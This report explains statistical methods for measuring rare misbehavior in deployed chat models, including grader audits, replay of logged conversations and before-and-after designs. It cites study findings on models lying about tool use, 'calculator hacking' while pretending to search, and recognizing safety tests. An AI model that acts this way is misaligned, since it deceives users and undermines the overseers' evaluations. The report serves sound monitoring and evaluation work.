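The most direct check is to have people label a random sample from each arm without knowing which arm an item came from or what the grader decided. The developer can then apply prediction-powered inference separately in each arm and compare the results. The comparison remains valid even if the grader errs differently between arms.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested this idea on four simulated AI agents whose successes and failures looked different to the grader. Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With random human audits, the largest bias stayed below 0.3 points. The developer can audit uncertain cases more often, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the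 analysis reweights by it.

For the rare violation in the worked example, the best allocation makes a flagged item about 90 times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one. By this report's calculation, this weighting achieves the same precision as a uniform audit with about one-eighth as many human labels.

Auditing only flagged items can't show which violations the grader missed, and an intervention can change which ones it misses. If a grader catches 90% of bad replies in the control arm and 80% in the treated arm, an intervention that leaves the true rate of bad replies unchanged appears to reduce it by 11%. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found this kind of error in job postings. A language model labeled which jobs were remote, and a check of the postings it had labeled as remote found no problem. But it had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap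 between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. A blind audit of both the postings labeled remote and those labeled not remote corrected the error.

Auditing unflagged items takes a lot of work because missed violations are rare among them, only one in 200,000 in the worked example. Risk scores from a different model can help find these violations. The developer can also run simple tests that can reveal, but not rule out, that the grader is sensitive to style. One such test is to add the new model's typical opening sentence to old replies and count how many grades change.

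All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the grader's estimated sensitivity and false positive rate measure only its agreement with those labels. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three human reviewers had an F1 score about 3 points higher than a single reviewer's, measured against expert labels.

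Small human error rates matter for the same reason as small machine error rates. In the worked example, humans review 100 false alarms for every 4.5 real violations, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms adds 5 false violations, more than the number of real ones. A majority vote of three such reviewers would add only about 0.7 if their mistakes were independent, but people tend to make the same mistakes on borderline cases.

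Adding reviewers cannot settle cases in which experts disagree about what counts as a violation. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only about three-quarters of replies. A developer can report the effect under both a strict and a lenient definition. If the intervention reduces violations under both, the disagreement does not change the direction of the effect. If the direction depends on the definition, the experts have to agree on one before more data can help.

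## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can see how a new model handles real conversations before releasing it by having it reply to logged messages that people wrote to the previous model. This method, called replay, exposes no users to a faulty model. It also lets the developer compare two models on identical prompts, which a live experiment cannot do because each user gets only one version.

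### How OpenAI forecasts misbehavior

Williams and colleagues use replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and language-model graders label each reply for the 20 known kinds. The share of replies showing each known kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders label real traffic to check the forecast.

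The study's conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those kinds of use.

Models can often recognize conventional safety tests and may then behave differently. Replay also reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests.

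The method replays only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But replaying a single reply cannot measure the effect of safety interventions that work by changing what users do next, such as a banner that leads someone to call a hotline.

### Counting only the conversations where two models differ

In the earlier example, graders found 40 bad turns per 100,000 without an intervention and 30 with it, and the difference was not significant. Suppose the same numbers come from two models that replied to the same 100,000 conversations:

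| | New model's reply is bad | New model's reply is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's reply is bad | 25 | 15 |
| Old model's reply is fine | 5 | 99,955 |

The 25 conversations where both models fail and the 99,955 where neither does give no information about which model is better. That leaves the 20 conversations where exactly one model fails, which split 15 to 5. If the models were equally safe, the coin-toss method gives a probability of about 4% for a split at least that uneven, so the difference is now significant. This is McNemar's test.

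Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from √70, or about 8.4, to √20, or about 4.5. The 95% interval now runs from a fall of 1 per 100,000 to a fall of 19, whereas with separate groups it ran from a fall of 26 to a rise of 6. Pairing removes the part of the noise that comes from one group happening to contain more difficult conversations than the other.

Pairing helps more when the two models fail in the same conversations. Let *c* be the share of the old model's failures that the new model repeats. For a small effect, pairing multiplies the required number of conversations by about 1 − *c*. Detecting a 10% drop in fabricated facts took about 490,000 turns per arm with independent groups. If *c* is 60%, about 196,000 conversations are enough, each with a reply from both models.

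Pairing helps little when failures are mostly random. If a model fails on 5% of its attempts at each risky conversation, a second model with a similar failure rate will repeat only about 5% of the first one's failures, and pairing reduces the required sample by only 5%. The developer can estimate *c* in advance by having the old model reply twice to the same conversations.

Williams and colleagues compared overall rates for each type of misbehavior. They did not report a paired test of this kind, although replay data would allow one.

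### Good at large changes, no better than chance at small ones

The simplest forecast is whether a type of misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of real prompts that had caused misbehavior. Challenging Prompts covers nine types of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

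The evidence favors replay, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Replay was right in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on the same paired test. In three of the five, Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from either model, so it predicted no change, which counted as an error.

In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to guessing. Some of these changes were probably noise in the live data, so no method could have predicted them. For example, the rate of violent content went from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with only about 23 cases for each model.

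Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Type of misbehavior | GPT-5.2's live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

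OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across models as a factor of 1.5. A forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10.

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. Replay was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly to be expected, because assuming no change works best where little changed. A developer also does not know beforehand which types will change little.

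### Two corrections to the preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before GPT-5.4's release. The rule scores each forecast by how improbable it made the number of bad turns that graders later found. A sign-flip test checks whether replay's average advantage could be due to chance. If neither method is better, each category's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many favor replay at least as strongly as the real data.

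The team improved its replay system after the release and filed new forecasts on April 20, 2026. The model was already in use, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The team later found that an error in the code had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The team had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse.

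| Version of the analysis | *p* against "no change" | *p* against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final analysis does not support the claim that replay beats assuming no change. It still favors replay over Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

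A few common faults largely determine the average score. Replay did much better than the no-change assumption on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these differences nearly cancel out. Most of its remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

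### Errors from the replay system and from changing prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay system differs from the live product, or because people write different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Any difference between the rates in that replay and GPT-5.4's live rates must come from the replay system or from chance. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of different prompts.

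The replay system caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the errors arose mainly because the replay system generated replies with different software from the live product. The team has since fixed this.

Changes in prompts are harder to prevent. Rates also vary within a single model's deployment, so recent conversations are probably the best source. OpenAI used the method again with recent GPT-5.4 conversations before releasing GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.5 safety report, OpenAI warns that both the traffic and the company's processing change over time.

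Replay is especially difficult when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. This second model was given the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

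A separate model then judged which continuation of each session was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

### What this means for a 10% effect

A median error of a factor of 1.5 is much larger than most effects in this report. If an intervention lowers a rate from 10 to 9 per 100,000, a forecast of 6.7 or 15 cannot show whether it worked. More conversations would not solve this, because they reduce only the error that comes from chance.

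To measure an intervention, the developer should therefore compare two replays rather than a replay and a live rate. The old model has to reply again in the same replay system, even though its original replies are in the logs. Otherwise, differences between the replay system and the live product would look like an effect of the intervention. If the system hides 40% of bad replies from both models, the relative effect stays the same.

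This cancellation fails when the replay system affects the models differently. For example, if an intervention makes a model search the web more often, that model's replies depend more on how realistic the simulated searches are. A paired replay can measure precisely how much an intervention reduces bad replies in the replay system, but a small effect still needs confirmation in live traffic.

### New kinds of misbehavior

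Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any type of misalignment that their 20 categories did not cover. To set a detection threshold, they assumed that an audit would notice any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types and a 5% total risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each.

The audit can reliably find a type of failure only if its rate is at least about 2.86 per 100,000 turns. At that threshold, a type would occur 20 times on average in about 700,000 turns, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. A type half as common would average 10 occurrences and fall short of 10 almost half the time. Self-harm failures, at 3.7 per 100,000, are only slightly above the threshold, so an unknown failure has to be nearly as common as these for the audit to find it reliably.

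The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new type of misalignment. This result is reliable only if the audit detects any type that occurs 10 times, and the team has only one case to support that assumption. When the team audited replays for GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment in that period. This was an easy test because the team already knew about calculator hacking and it was fairly common.

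For much rarer failures, a larger replay increases the expected number of occurrences only in proportion to its size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a replay of one million.

### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The rates they estimated differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for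 guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehavior, and 95% of its predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in replayed WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the live one, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

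WildChat works much less well for faults involving tools and long tasks. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some graders rely on. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

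Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This agreement may mean that ordinary conversations provide some information about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest it may also mean that common faults, such as made-up facts, largely determine both scores. They add that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

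An outsider can use WildChat for a paired comparison by sending the same prompts to two models. Pairing improves precision as much as it would with private data, but the result describes the kinds of conversations people had in 2023 and 2024.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Some failures are too rare to appear in any feasible replay. Researchers can still estimate how likely they are, because a model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but complied at least once with 74% of the requests when it gave 10,000 random replies to each.

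A language model judged those replies, and its false alarms could account for part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have at least one false alarm.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst prompts in a sample. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities. Under their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability toward zero by a constant factor.

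Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. Written as powers of ten, these rates have exponents of −6 and −4, so the second exponent is two-thirds of the first. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives about −2.7, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 1 in 460. One more multiplication gives about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

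Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling replies.

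A developer can use these forecasts to learn that a failure will probably appear at scale, but errors of up to a factor of ten are far too large to show whether an intervention reduced the risk by a quarter. The trend also depends on only ten prompts, so it varies with which prompts are sampled. The tests used the same kinds of prompts for the forecast and the outcome, so they do not show how well the method works when users change their behavior.

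### Borrowing from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the reweighting idea from the previous section to replies instead of posts. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then collect replies from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version writes a harmful reply with probability 10% and the original with 0.01%, that reply counts as 0.001 of a failure.

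The method works only if the two versions are similar enough, because otherwise a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a failure probability near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would contain no failure about 95% of the time. The comparison can't detect errors by the judge, because the same judge labeled the replies for both methods.

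A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to live use, because the risk depends so much on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of replying harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

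In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they mix it with the original in varying proportions by blending the two models' scores for possible next words. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting where compliance is common, and extend the trend to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% when the original's share of the blend rises from 50% to 60%, and keeps falling tenfold with each further 10-point increase, the original complies once in a million tries.

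The test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed. Of 200 harmful requests, the test kept those that got no harmful reply in 100 tries. The goal was to tell which of these would get at least one in 100,000. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it separated them better than importance sampling did.

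The 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests by risk, which is easier than estimating their exact rates. The straight-line trend is also only an empirical pattern, observed in one model. In the example above, if each step after 60% divided compliance by 8 instead of 10, the true rate would be 2.4 times the estimate.

All these methods also require access that outsiders often lack. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and Pernice and Aranguri's needs a version of the model that fails more often.

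### When the estimate is zero

The most controlled tests use very small models, for which researchers can find the true rate by brute force. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often models with one to four layers would produce a particular next token (roughly, a word) in response to random text. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

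Importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that make the model produce a particular word, did best overall. A second method, which fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to its extremes, did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that both approaches can fail badly for the rarest words. The search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. The main method based on internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats parts of that activity as independent when they are not.

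The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because its estimates were too high. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough for release may prefer that bias, but a developer comparing a model before and after an intervention needs to know that the bias is the same in both cases.

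## Before-and-after comparisons in live traffic

A small effect found in replay still needs to be confirmed in live traffic, ideally with a randomized control group. But many safety changes reach every user at once, leaving no control group. The developer can then only compare the rates of bad replies before and after the change, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

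### Why some changes have no control group

Some changes are too urgent for an experiment. In early January 2026, the chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualized pictures of women and minors on the social network X. X began limiting Grok's image generation about a week later, according to news reports cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). Keeping a control group that could still make sexual images of minors would have been indefensible, and illegal in many countries.

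Developers may also be unwilling to withhold a measure they expect to protect suicidal users. This ethical objection is weaker when they are unsure the measure works.

Other changes are rules that a company wants to apply to everyone. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to the company, quoted in *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end the chat of any user who seems fixated on violence, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI said these safeguards would start rolling out within a few weeks. When a rollout is gradual, the developer can choose at random which users get the change first and use the rest as a temporary control group, without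 delaying the rollout.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, it published estimates of how common conversations with people in distress are and how much the model's replies had improved.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
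| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, August model and October model | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by its chief executive's count. Of those users, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

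The reductions in live traffic are relative to the August 15 version of the model. OpenAI does not mention a control group, so this appears to be a before-and-after comparison. It therefore also includes any effect of other safeguards that OpenAI rolled out in the same period, such as routing sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines as undesired, so an unknown part of the improvement may be a reduction in minor lapses.

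OpenAI did not publish the rates of undesired replies before and after the update, the number of conversations it graded, the dates of the traffic or any confidence intervals, so outsiders cannot calculate how many undesired replies the update prevented. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%.

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their ratings don't check the same change. The 39% fall they found is also fairly imprecise. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and the clinicians rejected half of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 50%. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, so grading errors could have shifted the result in either direction.

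The hard tests compare the August and October models, so changes in what users wrote cannot explain the result. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, which favors almost any new model. The replies probably improved, but the results are a poor guide to how much they improved in everyday use.

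OpenAI warned that, for conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can change the published numbers considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 sensitive conversations and graders find 200 undesired replies, a rate of 20%. OpenAI then broadens the detector to flag 2,000 conversations. The additional 1,000 are milder and contain only 20 undesired replies. The rate falls by 45%, to 11%, although the model has not changed.

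### Why a large fall can survive this design

Chance is a minor problem for a 65% fall. By the sample size rule, a few dozen undesired replies in the earlier period are enough to detect it, compared with about 6,280 for a 5% fall. A change in traffic or measurement at the same time as the intervention is a greater danger. The table shows how large such a change would have to be to produce the whole fall, and what the true effect could be if such changes moved the rate by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

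| Measured fall | Change that would explain all of it | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Factor of 1.05 | From a 37% fall to a 43% rise |
| 65% | Factor of 2.9 | From a 48% fall to a 77% fall |
| 80% | Factor of 5 | From a 70% fall to an 87% fall |

A new grader or a busy news week can easily change a rate by 5%, but a 2.9-fold change takes something drastic, such as a much broader detector. OpenAI's update therefore probably did reduce undesired replies substantially, though the true reduction could be well above or below 65%.

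### How much rates move under one model

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehavior rates in ChatGPT traffic varied during each GPT-5-series model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. At the median across categories, the variation within a deployment was larger, but above the 75th percentile, the change between models was. A typical change between models would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but the largest changes would stand out.

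Some of the variation within each deployment comes from OpenAI's own updates to system prompts and other adjustments. Chance also contributes. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. A type of misbehavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice in such a week, so its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with unusually small samples, which only partly solves this problem. Their finding is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, but it does not measure how much user behavior itself changes.

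### An error floor that more data does not lower

Drift is any change in a measured rate over time that the intervention did not cause. It can come from new users, school holidays, news events, other product changes or a revised grader. Grading more turns reduces the error from chance but leaves drift as it was. If each period contains *E* bad turns and drift between the periods has a standard deviation of *d*, the standard error of the relative change is approximately

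√(2/*E* + *d*²).

The table uses GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns and assumes a drift of 10%. Each figure is the minimum detectable effect at 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Graded turns in each period | Smallest detectable change without drift | With 10% drift |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 26% | 38% |
| 700,000 | 8% | 29% |
| 7 million | 2.6% | 28% |
| 70 million | 0.8% | 28% |

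With 10% drift, a before-and-after comparison can't reliably detect a fall smaller than 28%, and grading 70 million turns instead of 700,000 barely helps. Detecting a 5% fall would require drift below about 1.8%, however many turns the developer grades.

An analyst who ignores drift will also be too confident. With 70 million turns per period, an ordinary 95% interval would extend less than 0.6% on either side of the estimate, so a 10% change due only to drift would look highly significant. The developer can estimate *d* by making the same comparison at past dates when nothing changed. If the rate often moved by 10% between those periods, a 10% fall after a launch could easily be drift.

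Developers can remove some kinds of drift directly. If the grader was revised, they can relabel a stored sample of old conversations with the current grader. If the mix of topics changed, they can compare rates within each topic and give each topic the same weight in both periods. Four other designs use additional data to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. The examples below use invented numbers, given as bad replies per 100,000 turns.

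### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series estimates a trend from many measurements before the launch, then extends that trend past it. The effect is the gap between the extended trend and the observed rates. The design assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the rate changed at the launch.

Suppose the weekly rates are 50, 48, 46 and 44 before a launch and 39, 37, 35 and 33 after it. The rate was already falling by 2 a week before the launch. If that trend had continued without the launch, the next four rates would have been 42, 40, 38 and 36, with an average of 39. The actual average was 36, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3, or 8%. A simple comparison of the averages before and after, 47 and 36, gives a fall of 11, or 23%, because it includes the decline that was already under way.

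The estimate is sensitive to the slope. If the true trend was a fall of 1.5 a week, the expected average is 41 and the effect is 5. If it was a fall of 2.5 a week, the effect is 1. More weeks of earlier data make the slope more certain, but a single straight line is less likely to fit the whole period. Researchers could apply the method to OpenAI's October 2025 update if the company published weekly rates, but they could not separate the new model's effect from the effects of other safeguards launched at the same time.

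### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

If some countries get a new filter earlier than others, the countries still waiting show what happened without it. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the waiting countries from the change in the countries with the filter.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the filter | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Country still waiting | 50 | 45 | −5 |

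The estimated effect is −10 − (−5) = −5. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the filter. They can start at different levels.

For rates, "the same amount" can mean the same number of points or the same percentage. If both countries' rates would have fallen by 5 points without the filter, the first country's would have dropped from 40 to 35, and the filter prevented 14% of bad replies. If both would have fallen by 10%, the first country's would have dropped to 36, and the filter prevented 17%. We cannot tell from data for the two periods which assumption is right. The choice matters little for a filter that halves the rate, but a lot for one that prevents 3% of bad replies.

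Subtracting the before-and-after change in a country without the intervention from the change in a country with it removes drift that the two share, such as a shift caused by a new grader. If their rates drift independently, the subtraction adds the second country's drift to the first's and raises the error floor. Even without drift, the estimate combines four rates instead of two, so it needs twice as many events in each country and period to reach the same precision. Independent drifts are more likely to cancel out when the rollout covers many countries in random order.

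Late in a rollout, an analyst may compare countries that have just received the filter with countries that already had it. If the filter's effect is still growing in the earlier countries, this comparison subtracts their continuing improvement from the newcomers' improvement. The analyst should compare newcomers only with countries that have not yet received the filter.

### Synthetic controls

When no single country resembles the one that gets the intervention, the comparison can be a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated countries. The weights are chosen so that the average matches the treated country's past.

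| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, untreated | 40 | 44 | 36 | 40 |
| Country B, untreated | 20 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| 75% of A plus 25% of B | 35 | 40 | 33 | 38 |
| Treated country | 35 | 40 | 33 | 34 |

The weighted average matches the treated country exactly in all three earlier months. After the launch, the average is 38 and the treated country's figure is 34, so the estimated effect is a fall of 4, or about 11%. Comparing the treated country only with its own earlier average of 36 would have shown a fall of 2.

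The method assumes that the same weights would have kept matching without the intervention and that the intervention did not affect the untreated countries. With many countries and only a few months of data, some combination will match by luck and have no predictive value. One check is to pretend that each untreated country got the intervention and calculate its gap in the same way. With 19 untreated countries, the treated country's gap has to be the largest of the 20 for a *p*-value of 0.05.

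When a change reaches every country at once, no untreated countries remain for comparison, but the developer can use kinds of misbehavior that the change should not affect. For a change meant to reduce self-harm failures, these could include fabricated facts and false claims of completed work. This method requires that the rates of the different kinds rose and fell together in the past, which is doubtful if a separate grader labels each one.

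### Switching back and forth

In a switchback experiment, the developer turns an intervention on and off for all users in randomly chosen periods. The developer can then compare each "on" period with "off" periods close in time, and slow drift affects both about equally. The main assumption concerns carryover, an effect that continues after a switch. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Cochran with the first formal discussion of this risk, in 1939.

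Suppose a filter lowers the rate from 40 to 30 when it stays on, but half of the effect lags by one period whenever the filter is turned on or off, because users continue conversations that began under the previous setting.

| | Filter on now | Filter off now |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on in the previous period | 30 | 35 |
| Filter off in the previous period | 35 | 40 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 32.5 with the filter on and 37.5 with it off. The experiment would show a fall of 5, half the true effect. Comparing only periods that had the same setting as the period before gives 30 with the filter on and 40 with it off. That difference of 10 is the true effect if carryover lasts no longer than one period.

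*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) works out how often to switch. In one example where carryover lasts two hours, the best design makes a new random choice every two hours, with the first and last blocks twice as long, whether the analyst records data every half hour or every hour. Carryover may last much longer for a chatbot, because a supportive conversation could change how someone uses the product for weeks. A switchback experiment would then take years.

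If carryover is short, this is the only one of the four designs in which the developer can lower the error floor just by running it longer. Suppose unrelated factors typically move each day's rate 10% above or below average, independently of other days. With 50 days on and 50 days off, the standard error from this variation is 10% × √(2/50) = 2%, so the experiment could detect an effect of 5.6%. Adding more days would reduce this error, but grading more turns per day would not. The ethical objection remains, because the developer repeatedly withdraws a protection from everyone. A developer who can accept that could usually randomize users instead, which handles drift better. Switching is mainly useful when users affect one another, for example when banned users move to accounts in the other arm.

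### Safety reports in 2026

After the October 2025 figures appeared, the technology newsletter Platformer said it hoped that within a year OpenAI would publish data showing whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's 2026 publications contain many related numbers, but most are test scores, forecasts or counts rather than rates measured in live traffic before and after a change.

Williams and colleagues report the closest thing to a live comparison. Replies that encouraged harmful emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. That is about 25 cases in the first sample and 225 in the second, so chance cannot explain the rise. The 80% fall of 2025 concerned a different model and any reply that fell short of the guidelines, so the two results do not contradict each other. When GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's conversations in replay, its rate was only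 10.6, so the rise does not show that GPT-5.4 is worse. It may come from what users wrote or from differences between the replay system and the live product.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) avoids drift by comparing two replays of the same kind of traffic. It forecasts that replies that break the mental health rules will fall by roughly 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, and that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%. Both forecast changes were significant at the 10% level, without a correction for testing several categories. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live traffic because it had changed its replay system too much in the meantime.

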